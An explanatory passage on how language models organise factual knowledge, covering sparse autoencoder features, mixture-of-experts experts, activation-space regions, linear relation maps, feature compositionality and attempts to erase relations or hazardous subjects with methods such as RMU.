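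A concept may also lie along a direction that matches no single neuron. With two neurons, a model could represent genetics as (1, 1) and tax law as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both subjects, but the directions are perpendicular, so a probe can separate the subjects perfectly. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this case among the ways a neuron can have several meanings without superposition. Superposition means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

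Researchers often find such directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and writes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so tracing one computation needn't involve more neurons than features. But a model could still use different sets of neurons for two facts about biology, even if each set is small.

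Mixture-of-experts models contain a larger ready-made unit, called an expert. A layer has many experts, each of them an MLP, and sends each token to only a few. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes the automatic interpretation of hundreds of experts and reports that they handle fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They aren't broad specialists, such as the biology expert that a model might have if it kept its knowledge of biology together.

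The tokens an expert handles don't establish which facts its weights store. But an expert can contribute its facts only when the model sends it a token. If one expert stored most of a model's knowledge of biology, it would have to receive a lot of biology text, and researchers would probably notice.

### Regions of activation space

Researchers can also look for groupings in the activations. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation space at one layer into thousands of regions and describe each activation by its region and its position within that region:

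$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$. Each region has its own ten directions, the columns of $W_k$, which describe how activations vary within it. The variable $z$ gives the position along these directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise.

The researchers fitted the regions to 100 million activations from general text, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. One broad region in Llama covers film and television genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centre makes words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely. Within the region, one direction leads towards fantasy and adventure, another towards television, and a third towards detective and spy stories. A narrow region covers the single word "National", and its directions separate sports leagues from historic registers and political committees.

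Many themes span several regions. Happiness and surprise, for example, have separate regions within a larger neighbourhood for emotions. Shafran and colleagues examined 670 regions and the three nearest neighbours of each. In 61% of cases at least one neighbour had the same theme, and in 20% all three did.

The size of a region depends on the model and on how many regions the researchers ask for. They tried 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000, and larger numbers gave a higher proportion of narrow regions, especially in Gemma, where regions tended to form around particular words. Most of Llama's regions remained broad even with 32,000. A subject might therefore occupy one region in one analysis and a dozen in another analysis of the same model.

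To test whether regions correspond to something the model uses, the researchers tried to change one attribute of a place, such as its continent, by intervening only on selected parts of the model's activation. They also tried to change which option the model picks in a multiple-choice question by intervening on its record of the answer's position. The table gives the percentage accuracy of these interventions. The last column shows results for distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn the best directions for each attribute.

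| Model | Attribute | SAE features | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
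| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

Regions did better than SAE features on every test. Part of the advantage may come from the training data, because the researchers fitted new regions for these tests to the benchmark's own training examples, while the SAEs were trained on general text.

The centres of the regions were enough for the facts about places. When the researchers ignored the directions within each region in Gemma, accuracy stayed at 86% for continents, 64% for languages and 59% for countries, but it fell from 80% to 39% for answer position. Cities on the same continent therefore seem to have activations near one another, so this kind of geographical knowledge is held together in activation space. The weights that produce those activations could still be spread across many layers.

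Regions also offer a different way to steer. Instead of adding a fixed vector, Shafran and colleagues move the activation $x$ part of the way towards a region's centre:

$$x'=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu = x+\alpha(\mu-x)$$

The shift depends on where the activation starts. If the centre is (4, 4) and $\alpha$ is 0.5, an activation at (2, 0) moves by (1, 2), while one at (0, 2) moves by (2, 1). The two also end up closer together. At $\alpha=1$, both would move to the centre, and nothing would distinguish them at that layer.

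In Gemma, this roughly doubled the median steering score compared with SAE features. The score combines fluency with how well the text matches the intended concept. In Llama, the method raised the median by about a third on average, with weaker results at one of the two layers. It also beat mean-difference vectors in most settings, but did worse than prompting and a trained steering method.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the regions and the SAE features represented different concepts, and some concepts are easier to express than others. All the steered texts also continued the same short prompt, "I think that", so the test gives little evidence of whether the method works across many inputs.

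Dividing the space into smaller regions did not consistently improve steering. The researchers judged each region against a description of its own theme, so narrower regions had narrower targets. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that narrower targets are always easier to steer towards.

### One map for a whole relation

Facts can also share a relation. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, the 2023 paper with the example of Miles Davis and the trumpet, tests how simply a model gets from a subject to an attribute. Write $s$ for the activation at the subject's name and $o$ for the final activation that determines the answer. Many layers of nonlinear computation lie between them, which together make up some function $F$. Near one example, $s_0$, a first-order approximation replaces this function with a linear map and a constant:

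$$F(s)\approx F(s_0)+J(s-s_0)=Ws+b$$

Here $J$ contains the rates at which each coordinate of the output changes with each coordinate of the input, so $W=J$ and $b=F(s_0)-Js_0$.

An approximation made near one musician might not work for another. But for some relations, the same $W$ and $b$ reproduce the model's answers for many subjects. For other relations, the model answers correctly, but no single $W$ and $b$ reproduce its answers across subjects.

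Where one map works, the divisions in the model's knowledge cut across subject areas. The map from musicians to instruments is the same for Miles Davis and Cat Stevens, and the difference between their instruments comes from their activations. To answer where Davis was born, the model starts from the same activation but needs a different map. That birthplace map may also work for scientists and politicians. Facts about music would then share some mechanisms with each other and some with facts unrelated to music.

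This agrees with Dai and colleagues' finding that facts with the same relation share more neurons. But $W$ summarises everything the later layers do to the subject's activation, so it need not correspond to a single matrix in the network. The failure of a linear map also doesn't mean that the knowledge is scattered, since one layer could carry out a nonlinear step.

### Do the parts add up?

If a model's knowledge consisted of separate parts that didn't interact, the combined effect of several parts would be the sum of their individual effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether this holds for SAE features. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed different subsets of them from the activation, and measured the effect on the output. They then fitted a model that adds up the effects of single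 features, and another that also includes an adjustment for every pair.

Their main measure is the share of the variation that the best model of single effects leaves unexplained:

$$\text{SAR}_1=\frac{\text{variation unexplained by single effects}}{\text{total variation}}$$

Suppose that keeping either of two features raises a score by 1, but keeping both raises it by only 1.5. The four possible scores are then 0, 1, 1 and 1.5. Their variance is about 0.297, of which the interaction accounts for 0.016, so $\text{SAR}_1$ is about 0.05. $\text{SAR}_1$ can therefore be low even when the effects don't add up exactly. Here, adding the separate effects gives 2 for the pair, but the true score is 1.5.

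Across six behaviours in three models, the effects of single features predicted the ranking of new combinations with an average rank correlation of 0.98. Including the effects of pairs raised this to nearly 1. In all three models, recalling facts from CounterFact left more variation unexplained than copying a word or making a verb agree with its subject. This suggests that factual recall depends more than the other two tasks on how features combine.

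Adding features to steer a model was much less predictable. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B and scored the combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On combinations they hadn't used for fitting, summing the directions' individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and the predicted ranking correlated with the actual one at 0.59. Including the effects of pairs reduced the unexplained share to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.78.

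The tasks and features differ, so steering may not be the only reason for the gap. But adding several directions can push an activation further from its normal state than removing already active features would.

Ma and colleagues report that the effects vary across subject areas, so a combination that raises the overall score may be a poor choice for biology. This also means that two subject vectors that each improve MMLU accuracy might not improve it when added together. That wouldn't show that the subjects share weights, because the effects of two vectors can interact in any later layer.

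### Removing a relation or a subject

Removing knowledge is a more direct test of whether it is stored together. Dai and colleagues tried to erase four whole relations from BERT. For each relation, they found the 20 neurons most often linked to its facts and set those neurons' output vectors to zero. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability the model typically assigns to the right answer.

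| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28 | 38 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The damage was selective but less impressive than the doubled perplexities suggest. BERT had little knowledge of birthplaces or occupations to begin with, typically giving the right answer a probability below 1 in 1,000. It did best on citizenship, where the typical probability fell only from about 1 in 28 to 1 in 38. Twenty neurons clearly contribute to these relations, but most of BERT's knowledge of citizenship remained without them.

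Attempts to remove a whole subject use less precise methods. Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced one called RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which concerns hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU trains a few layers so that hazardous text produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before. If $h$ is the new activation, $h_0$ the original one and $u$ the random direction, the training minimises

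$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\|h-cu\|^2+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\|h-h_0\|^2$$

where $c$ sets the length of the random vector and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method protects ordinary text.

RMU brought accuracy on the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions close to chance and barely changed the overall MMLU score. The models retained general biology and computer science fairly well, but they also lost introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. The side effects fell mostly on neighbouring subjects, and an average over all of MMLU largely hides them.

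Later researchers recovered much of the knowledge that RMU seemed to have removed. This is unsurprising because RMU's training only disrupts the activations that hazardous text produces at one layer, without identifying the weights that hold a fact. The disruption can prevent a model from using a fact that its weights still contain.

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy used SAE features for biology to stop two small Gemma models from answering some of the same hazardous biology questions. Single features could do this with few side effects outside biology. Using several features at once covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as RMU's.

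Setting the features to zero didn't work, so the researchers had to use negative values, which the features never take in normal use. If the model had depended on those features alone to recall the facts, setting them to zero would have been enough.
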